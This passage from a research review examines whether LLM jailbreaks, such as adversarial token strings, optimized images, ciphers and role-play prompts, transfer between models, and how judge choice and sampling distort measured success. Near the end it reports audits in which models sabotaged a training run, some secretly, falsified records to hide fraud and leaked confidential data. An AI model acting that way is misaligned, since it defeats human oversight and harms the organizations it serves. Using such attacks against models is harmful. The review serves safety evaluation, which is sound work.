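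The system message does not fully explain which models resist. Gemma-7B had no system message, yet it resisted all nine strings. The three models in the table that learned by fine-tuning alone had the Llama 2 safety message during their training, but they still broke quickly.

The four models in the table give the cleanest comparison because they all started from the same pretraining run. Even so, Llama2-7B-Chat probably differs from the others in the amount and variety of its safety training, as well as in the method. Perhaps fine-tuning alone would protect a model if the examples were numerous enough and included attacks. Conversely, preference optimization may not always protect a model. Meade and colleagues class GPT-3.5 with the preference-optimized models, but strings transferred to it in both studies.

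The results show that a model can refuse plain requests almost perfectly and still have little resistance to an automated search for failures. It is still unclear whether preference optimization makes models more resistant or merely tends to accompany more thorough safety work. A cleaner experiment would train one base model twice on the same safety data, using preference optimization in only one of the runs, and then attack both versions.

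### Jailbreaks in images

Image jailbreaks provide stronger evidence that failures can be specific to one model. An image jailbreak is a picture whose pixels a search has adjusted so that a vision-language model answers harmful requests sent with it. A vision-language model has a vision component that turns the picture into numbers, a language model that writes the reply, and usually a small network connecting them.

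Schaeffer and colleagues used a suite of models that differ in these components in known ways, and trained 18 more by combining six language models with three vision components. The search maximized the log-probability of a harmful reply, much as the text searches do. Claude 3 Opus then scored whether the target's replies were harmful and useful to someone with a harmful goal, so nonsense did not count as success.

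Image attacks developed separately against 30 models all succeeded on their source model, typically in fewer than 500 steps. Each resulting image worked with many different harmful requests but had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing a vision component or a language model with the source made no difference, and neither did whether the language model had safety training.

Optimizing an image against several models at once did not make it transfer to other models either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models, and each image broke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests that the search was flexible enough to fit each model separately. The shared-weakness view predicts instead that such an image would have to exploit something the eight models have in common.

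Strong defences cannot explain why these images failed to transfer. Building a vision-language model often undoes some of the language model's safety training, and many of these models gave some harmful replies without any attack. In the text experiments, the targets that broke under strings found on other models were the weak ones. Here, images found on other models had no effect even on weak targets, although searching directly on each target broke it quickly.

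### How similar the models had to be

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer between nearly identical models, where it should be easiest. The models in each comparison started with the same vision component, language model and initial connecting network, and differed in one detail of later training. In the two cases with numerical results, the image scored about 87.5% on the model under attack.

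| What differed in the target's training | Score without the image | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Two more passes over the same data | About 30% | About 40% |

With additional training data, the image kept between a third and three-fifths of its effect, measured as the rise in score over the level without the image. After two more passes over the same data, it kept about a sixth. It kept more at earlier checkpoints, after a quarter or half a pass, so transfer faded as training continued even though the data and design stayed the same.

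In another comparison, the image did not transfer at all between two nearly identical models. In one, the connecting network and language model were trained together, while in the other, the connecting network was first trained alone.

Pooling models did help when they were near-copies of the target. An image built using eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well on the target as on those eight, except when the target had the extra training stage. This is evidence for a shared weakness, but only within a group whose members are more like versions of one model than like models A and B. Schaeffer and colleagues had no mathematical definition of how similar models must be for an image to transfer.

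Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed an earlier claim, made by Niu and colleagues in 2024, that image jailbreaks transferred to several other open models. Niu and colleagues had counted a success whenever the reply did not begin with a listed refusal phrase, and had not reported rates for the models without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the target model the text from the published example of strong transfer without the image, the reply was almost the same. The reported success rate on that model, about 25%, was also close to the rate they found across their own models with no attack.

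Later work has refined their result more than overturned it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that image attacks can transfer between models whose internal geometries are sufficiently aligned, which fits the partial success among near-copies. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported image jailbreaks that beat an earlier method by about 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method uses the target models' responses to guide its search, so these results do not show that failures found on one model carry over to another without further searching. The paper still lists poor transfer between models as a common limitation of earlier image jailbreaks.

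### Replies from the shared-weakness side

The first camp has not conceded. In 2025 Ball and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, described the transfer of strings as "empirically well-established". They say strings often transfer, which is compatible with most strings failing on most models. Defenders of shared weaknesses can also challenge the negative results directly.

One reply is that strings that rarely work on their source model transfer poorly because they have few successes to carry over. This fits some of the evidence well. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the three strings found by direct search had an average ΔASR of only 4.0 points. Two of them produced no harmful replies, so the third must have worked on just three of the 25 requests. Even if half of those successes carried over, the string would break another model only once or twice. The failure of these strings on Llama2-7B-Chat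 is therefore almost no evidence about what the two models share.

The opposite direction is a better test. In the replication, strings found on Llama2-7B-Chat succeeded on half of the search requests on average under the older judging method, but strings from this model did not transfer reliably to the 13B version. Vicuna is an even better source for this test. Strings found on it in the replication succeeded on 88.5% of the search requests, but similar strings had no effect on three of the targets. The image jailbreaks were strong on every source model. The reply therefore explains many of the failed transfers between preference-optimized models, but not the main negative results.

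Another objection is that one search method cannot represent them all, and the data support this. Meade and colleagues studied only gradient-guided token search and name this as a limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues also used gradients, and say that optimizing the images differently might have changed the results. Neither study tested readable prompts. The negative case therefore covers only failures that a search fits to a model's parameters. If the tester's 100 prompts came from an attacker model or from rewriting known jailbreaks, these two studies give little reason to expect them to fail on B.

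The models are also old. The text study covers small open models from 2023 and early 2024, none larger than 13 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for much larger systems. The image study used language models of the same generation. But the models' age would weaken the case against shared weaknesses only if newer models shared more of their failures, and there is little evidence that they do. Angell and colleagues found a tighter link among large models, but that finding rests on only six models. Angell also remarks that most current models refuse attack strings like those of 2023, but this doesn't show whether they still share other weaknesses, because developers may have trained them against this kind of attack alone.

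## How judging changes the measured transfer rate

Researchers disagree about transfer partly because they use different methods to decide whether a prompt has worked. Zou and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, Meade and colleagues used a harm classifier, and Angell and colleagues had a language model grade each reply. The same replies can give a high transfer rate under one judge and a low rate under another, and the gap is wider for some models than for others.

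### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide", where any reply without a listed phrase counts as a successful attack. Angell and colleagues point out that this checks only whether the model refused, not whether the reply contains harmful information relevant to the request. The method makes models that refuse in stock phrases look safer, including any that apologize and then comply, and makes models that ramble or refuse in unusual words look less safe. It also tends to overstate the success of the token-level searches of 2023, because a reply that opens by agreeing seldom contains a listed phrase.

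A refusal classifier is a model trained to recognize refusals however they are worded. Chang and colleagues used one called WildGuard. Any response that isn't classified as a refusal counts as a successful attack, even if it is useless or harmless. This makes models that decline openly look safer compared with models that respond to a harmful request by offering something safe.

Harm classifiers, such as the Llama-Guard model that Meade and colleagues used, check the reply for harmful content, so safe partial answers and garbled replies no longer count as breaks. This makes weak models look safer, even though their failure to help may have nothing to do with safety training.

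Graded rubrics try to measure how much help the user got. The best-known is StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A language model answers three questions about each reply: whether it explicitly refuses, how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and how specific it is from 1 to 5. The instructions tell the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula that combines the answers:

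score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

Refusal is scored 1 or 0, and the two ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse, with a specificity of 2 and a convincingness of 4, scores (0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.5, the level at which Angell and colleagues counted a break. Like harm classifiers, the rubric favours weak models. It also has no rating for accuracy, so a confident, detailed and wrong answer can score close to 1, even though the judge has to mention errors in its written reasoning.

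The name StrongREJECT now covers several judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) keeps the original question, which asks whether the reply explicitly refuses, while *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) drops the word "explicitly". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also counts a reply with no specific help as a refusal, and uses only the judge's answer to the refusal question. Under that version, a reply that agrees to help but provides nothing would count as a refusal, though it would not under the original.

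The table applies each definition, without error, to four invented replies to a harmful request.

| Invented reply | Phrase list | Refusal classifier | Harm classifier | StrongREJECT, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines in unusual words ("Let's leave that road untravelled") | Success | Refusal | Not harmful | 0 |
| Agrees warmly, then says only that planning is important | Success | Success | Depends on whether an empty attempt counts | Near 0 |
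| Repeats the request and drifts into unrelated text | Success | Success | Not harmful | Near 0 |
| Describes the subject's history in detail and omits anything dangerous | Success | Success | Not harmful | Possibly high |

None of the four replies gives dangerous help. If they were model B's replies to four of the tester's prompts, the phrase list would count all four prompts as transferred, the refusal classifier would count three, and the harm classifier would count at most one. The rubric could misjudge the last reply, because its original questions are about how specific and convincing the response is and don't require the specific content to be harmful.

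### How judge errors distort transfer

Real judges also misapply their own definitions, which can greatly change the measured transfer rate. Suppose a judge correctly labels every compliant reply but mislabels a third of refusals as compliant. If a set of prompts actually succeeds 50% of the time on model A and 10% of the time on model B, the judge will report 67% for A (50 plus a third of 50) and 40% for B (10 plus a third of 90). The true success rate on B is one-fifth of the rate on A, but the measured rate is three-fifths. This kind of error exaggerates transfer most when the target is most resistant, because the judge then has more refusals to misclassify.

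In Angell and colleagues' experiments, weaker judges significantly overestimated transfer because they often counted replies as successful jailbreaks when the model had neither refused nor produced anything harmful.

ΔASR subtracts the success rate without the attack, which removes the judge's error only if the judge errs equally often on plain requests and on jailbreaks. In an audit by Chang and colleagues, WildGuard correctly judged about 84% of replies to prompts from the two jailbreak sources and 91% to 94% of replies to prompts from the other five. Subtracting a plain-request baseline would therefore remove too little of the error.

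Judge errors that affect both models are harder to detect. Suppose models A and B each truly break on 10 of 100 prompts, with only one prompt in common. The true carry-over rate is 10%, which is what chance would give. Suppose both models also refuse another 30 prompts in an unusual style that the judge always mistakes for a break. Each model now appears to break on 40 prompts, 31 of them in common, so the measured carry-over rate is 78%. Dividing by B's apparent break rate of 40% gives 1.9 times chance, which suggests shared weaknesses, but the excess comes entirely from the shared style of refusal. If the judge made its errors on B alone and at random, the carry-over rate would also rise, but the ratio to chance would stay at about 1.

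A judge that performs well on one model's replies may also do badly on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pairing of model and attack. Accuracy depended heavily on the pairing, and many judges did little better than random guessing. In a transfer study, the source and target are different models, so the judge's error can differ between them.

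### Checking a classifier against human labels

Chang and colleagues checked their own judge in unusual detail. Rules first removed incoherent replies, such as those that repeated themselves or echoed the prompt. WildGuard then labelled the rest, and every non-refusal counted towards a model's vulnerability. To check these labels, two of the authors classified samples of replies by hand as refusals, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance or incoherent text. Each worked without seeing the model's name, the classifier's label or the other author's labels. They settled their disagreements before comparing their labels with the classifier's.

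One audit compared the classifier's labels with human labels on 400 replies to jailbreak prompts, drawn from all 150 models in the main experiment. The classifier labeled 54.9% of the replies compliant, while people labeled 29.7% compliant. Almost all of the classifier's errors were false positives. It flagged 97.7% of the replies that people considered compliant (its recall), but people considered only 52.8% of the flagged replies to be compliant (its precision).

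To correct the main results, Chang and colleagues multiplied the classifier's rates by its precision, which they estimated separately for the two sources of jailbreak prompts. Mean vulnerability across the 150 models fell from 0.528 to 0.278, with a 95% interval of 0.230 to 0.324, so nearly half of the apparent failures were false positives. An ASR from an unaudited refusal classifier could be wrong by a similar amount, particularly on jailbreak prompts.

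In an earlier audit of 1,200 replies from 15 models, the classifier also did worse than its users had predicted. They had expected an accuracy of at least 0.90 and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, but measured 0.88 and 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge can reach a high accuracy partly by chance if most replies belong to one class, so kappa or a separate precision figure is more informative.

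Correcting the average doesn't correct comparisons between models, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model than on another. In another check on four models, two had the same vulnerability according to the classifier, 0.493, but 0.267 and 0.339 according to human labels. With fewer than 300 usable replies per model, chance could account for much of the difference between the two human-labeled rates.

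The same check covered classifier errors shared between models. Two models built on one pretraining run often write nearly identical replies, so the classifier may make the same mistake on both. For such pairs, the correlation between the models' vulnerabilities across prompts was 0.77 under the classifier and 0.64 under human labels. For pairs from different pretraining runs, it was 0.57 and 0.48. Noise in the human labels also lowers correlations, so it could explain some of the drop. Under human labels, models from the same pretraining run were still more strongly correlated than models from different runs, so the classifier did not create that difference, though it may have enlarged it.

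The 58.7% carry-over rate between data recipes is less reliable than the correlations from the same study. An error that multiplies all of a model's rates by the same number leaves the correlations unchanged, but it can change the carry-over rate, which is based on prompts that the classifier labelled as non-refusals in at least 90% of replies. If the classifier consistently mistakes refusals to a certain prompt for non-refusals, that prompt will also seem to break both models reliably.

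Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Across the four models, one annotator labelled 322 replies "non-harmful compliance" and the other only 114. In 152 cases, one chose refusal and the other non-harmful compliance, and the same annotator chose refusal in 145 of them. How to label a safe partial answer, like the last one in the invented table, depends on how the categories are defined, and even people who wrote the labelling guide together can label the same answer differently.

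### One response or several

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can meet a refusal on one attempt and full compliance on the next. If a model complies with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per response | 1 response | 8 responses | 10 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
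| 1% | 1% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 65% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from PaLM-2 and one from each GPT model. With a 10% chance of success per reply, the measured success rate would have been 57% for PaLM-2 and 10% for the GPT models.

The choice between a mean and a maximum can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model B complies with each of 100 prompts one time in ten, while model C always complies with 30 of them and never with the other 70. The mean success rate, which describes someone who tries each prompt once, is 10% for B and 30% for C. The maximum, which describes an attacker who can keep trying, counts a prompt as a success if any of ten responses complies. This raises B's rate to about 65% and leaves C's at 30%.

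This variation is common. Angell and colleagues compared the highest and lowest of the ten scores for each prompt. The scores were identical for most prompts, but the gap was at least 0.75 for roughly a quarter of them, and for nearly one in five the scores ran from the lowest possible to the highest. A single response would misrepresent many of these prompts. Setting the sampling temperature to zero should make the model always choose its most likely next word, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, as two versions of GPT-4 still gave varying replies at that setting.

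Taking the maximum also amplifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly scores 5% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, a model that refuses every time still has a 40% chance of at least one false success in ten responses to a prompt. Refusals of the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so a real judge will more often misread all of them or none, and the inflation will be smaller.

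At the other extreme, a strict threshold lowers the measured carry-over rate. The 90% threshold of Chang and colleagues requires at least 18 non-refusals in 20 responses when all are coherent. A prompt that breaks a model half the time almost never meets this threshold, but it almost always succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Even a prompt with a true success rate of exactly 90% passes only 68% of the time, so the carry-over rate for such prompts would be 68% between two identical models. Any difference between that study's carry-over rates and a best-of-ten success rate would therefore mostly reflect the different thresholds.

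### Whether a jailbroken answer is useful

A prompt can overcome a model's refusal and still produce a poor answer, because decoding a cipher, keeping up a role or following a long list of rules can interfere with answering the question. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax, which is also the title of a 2025 paper by Nikolić and colleagues. Refusal classifiers don't measure the tax, while graded rubrics combine it with refusal in one score.

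Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax directly. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time with its thinking effort at maximum. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the text with ciphers. The others used role-play, injected instructions or adversarial strings. The test questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and other sciences, so the researchers could check answers against a key and did not need a judge. For each jailbreak and benchmark they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They then calculated

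relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points) and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The loss was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that needed the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mainly tested recall.

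Much of the difference between models came from the ciphers. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role-play and injected instructions reduced accuracy only slightly on models above Haiku 4.5, and token-level strings had almost no effect on the accuracy of any of them. An automated search targeting the filters around the models found prompts that reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%.

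The tax affects measured transfer because it depends on the model as well as the prompt. Suppose a cipher prompt gets past refusal in half of all attempts on both a small model and a large one. If the small model's answers score 0.3 on a rubric and the large model's score 0.9, their averages are 0.15 and 0.45, counting refusals as zero. A tester who searched on the small model might discard the prompt as weak, even though it would do much better on the large one. The difference in averages comes entirely from how well each model answers once it stops refusing. This could partly explain why ciphers transferred poorly among the smaller open models that Angell and colleagues tested.

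Multiple-choice scores probably understate the jailbreak tax. With four options, a model that has lost all its ability still gets about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative loss of 25%, but a 36% loss of the score above chance. In preliminary tests on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, Zhu and colleagues found that a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% on a task that required a series of actions. The low figures for the strongest models may therefore not apply to long practical tasks.

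### Scoring without a judge

Using an answer key removes the judge's errors but limits what a study can measure. The science questions are a proxy for harmful knowledge, and accuracy on them measures how much of its ability a model keeps when jailbroken, not how often the jailbreak gets past a refusal.

Another approach is to score refusals by fixed rules. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) did this for 12 models and 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In one part of the test, each model had to state in a fixed format whether it would refuse, comply or abstain. In the other part, it answered freely, and a reply without a refusal phrase in the relevant language counted as a jailbreak. The rules need little compute, and anyone who runs them on the same replies will get the same scores.

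The adversarial prompts in this benchmark contain harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, wrapped in typical jailbreak instructions. The researchers counted a model as jailbroken if it carried out the task. In the free-answer part, where models did not have to state a decision, every model had a jailbreak success rate of about 1.0. GPT-4o's rate was 0.51 when it had to state its decision. These rates show how the format affects refusal, but they can't show that any model gave dangerous help. The free-answer rates also can't distinguish one model from another, because they are all about 1.0.

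A human check of 600 replies found substantial agreement with the rules (a kappa of 0.68), and hedged refusals were the main source of false alarms. This check can confirm that the rules detect refusals, but not whether the other replies are harmful. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri put a unique marker in each prompt and searched the reply for it. This test is exact but narrow, since a model could give real help without repeating the marker.

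### What a comparable transfer study must report

The four studies in the table differ on nearly every setting that affects a success rate.

| Study | How it scores a reply | Responses per prompt | Length limit, in tokens | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | StrongREJECT rubric | 10 | 384 | 0.6 |
| Chang and colleagues | WildGuard's refusal label | 20 | 512 | 1.0 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Fixed rules | 1 | 256 | 0.3 |
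| Zhu and colleagues | Answer key | 1 for each of ten prompting strategies | 16,384 | 1.0 when reasoning |

A study of transfer from model A to model B should use the same judge for both and publish the judge's full instructions, since a name such as StrongREJECT does not specify the exact wording. For models that reason before answering, the study should also report which parts of the output the judge read. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gave the judge only the final answer, so harmful material in the reasoning did not count.

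The judge's error has to be measured separately for each model, using labelled replies from that model. With the invented judge that misread a third of refusals, precision is 75% on model A but only 25% on model B, because B refuses more. Multiplying B's measured rate of 40% by A's precision would give 30%, three times the true rate of 10%. Labelling enough replies takes a lot of work. Chang and colleagues had only 20 to 24 labelled replies per model, too few for a usable correction for each one, so they made one correction for each source of prompts. Labelling about 100 flagged replies per model would estimate precision to within roughly 10 percentage points.

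The number of responses and the rule for combining their scores should be the same for the source and target models. Reporting both the mean and the maximum score would let readers compare the results with more of the earlier work. A short limit on response length can cut off harmful content that follows a long disclaimer, or a refusal that follows initial agreement. A limit that suits a source model with short replies may hide the failures of a target model with longer ones.

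System prompts need the same care. They varied in Meade and colleagues' experiments, which made it harder to attribute the models' resistance to training. Giving every model the same system prompt isolates the effect of the models themselves, while using each developer's default better reflects what users would encounter. A study can use either approach if it reports which one it chose.

Finally, the success rates with and without the attack must be measured by the same procedure. Suppose a model complies with a plain harmful request 3% of the time. Over ten responses, the chance that it complies at least once is 26%. If a study gives the attack ten attempts and the plain request one, an attack that has no effect will appear to add 23 percentage points.

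## Nonsense strings compared with readable prompts

Researchers often expect readable prompts to transfer better than token strings. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, suggest that transfer often depends on a prompt's meaning rather than its exact tokens. Their measurements support this for some target models and contradict it for others.

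### Reasons to expect a difference, and reasons to doubt it

A gradient search optimizes a sequence of tokens, but the tester sends text to model B, whose tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) may split it differently. An invented fragment such as "veldronic" could reach one model as "vel", "dron" and "ic", and another as "v", "eld" and "ronic". B would then not receive the sequence the search found. Tokenizers also split ordinary sentences differently, but every capable model has learned to read those sentences.

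Strings may also depend on details that a little extra training removes. *Snare*, a 2026 paper on defending against such strings, reports that strings that worked on a base model stopped working entirely once the researchers added a small adapter trained as a defence. A readable role-play, by contrast, relies on the model's ability to follow a scenario, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful. Meaning also seems to matter less for strings. Ball and colleagues found that the similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicts whether a string that works for one will work for the other.

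Many readable jailbreaks resemble each other, so developers can collect them and train against them. Chu and colleagues found that Prompt-Guard, a small classifier, cut the average success of randomly mutated templates from 55% to 1%. For prompts that an attacker model wrote from scratch, success fell only from 64% to 59%.

Nonsense strings are easier to detect than readable prompts because they are less probable text. *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that blocks improbable prompts before they reach Vicuna. Attack success fell from 65.5% to 21.5% for nonsense strings, and from 66.0% to 48.8% for readable prompts from a genetic search. If a company puts such a filter in front of its model, strings will seem not to transfer even if the model itself shares the weakness.

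Some prompts that work through their meaning also need a capable target model. When Chu and colleagues translated their questions into Zulu, the attack succeeded on 79% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 76% with GPT-4, but on at most 21% with any of six other models. They attribute the gap to the GPT models being better at reading languages that are rare in training data.

### Prompts from one source under one judge

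Chu and colleagues ran nine kinds of search against Vicuna-7B and sent the resulting prompts to seven other models. They used 160 questions in 16 categories, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of 640 replies. A reply counted as a success only if it went beyond restating the question, answered as the attacker wanted and contained some of the requested content.

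The table shows success rates in percent for plain questions and six of the searches. The last two columns give averages for three Llama models (Llama 2, 3 and 3.1) and for the other four targets (ChatGLM3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2).

| Source of the prompts | Vicuna | Llama models | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, no attack | 52 | 36 | 42 |
| Gradient search for a token string | 87 | 30 | 37 |
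| Attacker model revising one prompt | 76 | 26 | 46 |
| Attacker model revising several prompts and dropping weak ones | 74 | 33 | 66 |
| Genetic search starting from known templates | 98 | 33 | 65 |
| Random mutation of known templates | 79 | 18 | 50 |
| Known template plus a searched string | 100 | 31 | 82 |

On the four non-Llama targets, readable prompts transferred better than nonsense strings, as is commonly claimed. The attacker model that revised several prompts succeeded 24 percentage points more often than plain questions, while the strings succeeded five points less often. Weak performance on the source model can't explain this, because the strings had succeeded more often on Vicuna, at 87% against 74%.

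But readable prompts vary greatly in how well they transfer. The attacker model that revised only one prompt was about as successful on Vicuna as the one that revised several, yet it gained only four points on the same four targets. The best method combined a readable template with a string found by random search. Chu and colleagues think it transferred well because its starting templates work on many models, so the readable part may explain most of the transfer.

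Two other searches attach more natural text to a request, so they could have shown whether readability itself helps. But their success rates on Vicuna were only 50% and 58%, compared with 52% for plain questions, so they added few successes that could transfer.

On the Llama models, none of the six methods beat plain questions on average. Some prompts may still have transferred, because the average combines requests that models nearly always refuse with requests that they usually answer. Across all seven targets and nine methods, transferred prompts raised the average success rate on questions about illegal activities from 3% to 24%, but lowered it on political questions from 84% to 73%. Even on questions about illegal activities, success rates on the Llama models were only 0%, 6% and 11%.

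The results are also a rough test of the tokenizer explanation. Vicuna and Llama 2 use the same tokenizer, so Llama 2 receives almost exactly the token sequence that the search found. Yet attacks on Llama 2 succeeded on only 33% of questions with Vicuna's strings, compared with 31% without them. A shared tokenizer is therefore not enough for the strings to transfer well, though a different one may make transfer harder.

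### Differences between model families

An attack's success can depend more on the target model than on the method. Chu and colleagues also tested a popular hand-written role-play template, inserting each question into the same text. It succeeded on 99% of questions with Vicuna and GPT-3.5, 62% with GPT-4, 13% with Llama 2 and none with Llama 3 or 3.1. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions without the template, so the template made it refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. Chu and colleagues infer that the Llama models may react to signs of a jailbreak as well as to harmful content. A readable prompt can therefore fail on a new model because the model recognizes its purpose, or at least its style.

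Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking?*, found a similar split. The paper's own attack did best on every target, so the results for rival methods are more informative here. The study took prompts that had worked on Vicuna-13B and counted a transfer only if the reply contained no refusal phrases and a classifier judged it harmful. Token strings did poorly on most targets. Prompts from random mutation reached 85.5% on Qwen-2 and 90.8% on GLM-4 but 14.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, so changing only the target moved the rate by as much as 76 points.

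The Qwen-2 figure is puzzling because the same mutation search succeeded on only 12.5% of questions when Zheng and colleagues ran it directly on Qwen-2. The search had found a working prompt for 88% of questions on Vicuna, and 85.5% of those prompts also worked on Qwen-2, so reusing them should have succeeded on about 75% of questions. Prompts from a second method that produces readable text transferred to Qwen-2 at 73%, but that method scored 0% when run on Qwen-2 directly. The direct searches may have stopped too early because they misclassified failed attempts as successes, but Zheng and colleagues don't explain the gap. The low Llama figure is easier to trust because Chu and colleagues saw the same resistance.

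Models also differ in which kind of attack they resist. Lochab and colleagues compared their method with results from HarmBench, a public benchmark that uses one classifier throughout. The table shows HarmBench's success rates, in percent, for searches run directly on three small open models. R2D2 is a model trained specifically against token strings.

| Model under attack | Plain request | Token string | Attacker model revising several prompts |
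|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24.3 | 65.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.8 | 32.5 | 9.3 |
| R2D2 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 60.8 |

Llama 2 was more vulnerable to nonsense strings, and R2D2 to readable prompts. These results come from direct attacks, but such differences also affect what a transfer study will find. In a study with R2D2 as the target, only readable prompts would appear to transfer, but that result would mostly reflect R2D2's training.

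The benchmark also includes versions of both attacks made for transfer to other models. On GPT-3.5, the strings reached 42.5% and the readable prompts 47.5%, against 33.0% for plain requests. On Gemini Pro, the strings did no better than plain requests, at 18.0%, while the readable prompts reached 31.2%. The readable prompts' advantage on GPT-3.5 was small, and the two attacks did not use the same source models.

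Lochab and colleagues tested transfer only for their own method, which trains an attacker model to write varied, readable prompts. Prompts found on GPT-3.5 worked in nearly four in five attempts against Vicuna but only about one in forty against Llama 2-7B. Prompts transferred much better from Llama 2 to Vicuna than in the reverse direction, which fits other evidence that failures transfer better from harder-to-attack models to easier ones.

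### Newer comparisons

In a 2026 experiment, *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* tested transfer from large models to very small ones. The researchers used gradient search, genetic search and an attacker model to produce 30,000 prompts against Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium, then sent the prompts to six models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. They judged all the replies with the same classifier. Transfer varied with the target and the search method. Token strings transferred well to SmolLM-135M, so they don't always fail on another model.

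The experiment provides less evidence of shared weaknesses than this suggests. Its control group used harmless instructions rather than harmful requests without jailbreaks, so it can't show how much the jailbreaks added. OPT-125M, one of the two targets where transfer was highest, is a base model that was not trained to refuse. It might have answered many of the requests without any attack.

The source model also affects how well strings transfer. In *Snare*, strings from Llama-3-8B transferred to other architectures better than strings from the other source models. Chu and colleagues took all their strings from Vicuna, so their comparison may underestimate what token search can achieve.

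None of these comparisons includes a target released after 2024. For the models they cover, they support a narrower version of the common claim, which is that some readable prompts transfer much better than token strings to models that have not learned to resist them, when the target and judge are the same. This is particularly true of prompts from searches that explore several lines at once or start from templates that already work widely. The advantage almost disappears on the Llama models. A tester who knows that the 100 prompts are readable but knows nothing about B's safety training still has a very wide range of plausible transfer rates.

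### Scenarios found by auditing agents

Newer search tools vary a whole situation rather than a single prompt. Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses one language model as an auditor to test another. The auditor starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how the auditor then builds a simulated scenario over many turns and can normally go back and try a different approach. The failures it looks for include helping with misuse, deception and sabotage, though the last two are not jailbreaks.

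Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 models with 111 seeds. *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on every target with each of two auditors, and three judge models scored each of the 362 resulting transcripts per target. Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

These audits compare models' average scores but don't measure how much their failures overlap. Two models could have the same average deception score and fail on completely different seeds. The auditor also adapts to each target's replies, so it searches afresh for failures in each model rather than testing whether failures found in one transfer to another.

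Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, came closer to a transfer test. They used Petri to find scenarios in which a model misbehaved, then ran each scenario 20 times on each of 12 or 13 recent models. The setting and the conflict stayed the same across runs, but the auditor still improvised its side of the conversation. GPT-5.5 judged every transcript.

| Behaviour | Models that showed it at least once | Lowest and highest count in 20 runs |
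|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a training run without permission, openly or secretly | 12 of 12 | 2 and 19 |
| Doing so secretly | 2 of 12 | 0 and 11 |
| Altering company records to hide possible fraud | 11 of 13 | 0 and 20 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | 7 of 13 | 0 and 3 |

Whether the failure appears shared across models or specific to one depends on how narrowly one defines it. All 12 models sometimes interfered with the training run, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost the only one to do so secretly, in 11 runs. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

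Gemini's count may be high partly because Lynch and colleagues had refined this scenario against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 during the search. Gemini also produced statements that it might be in a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. But it interfered secretly at similar rates in runs with such a statement (7 of 12) and without one (4 of 8).

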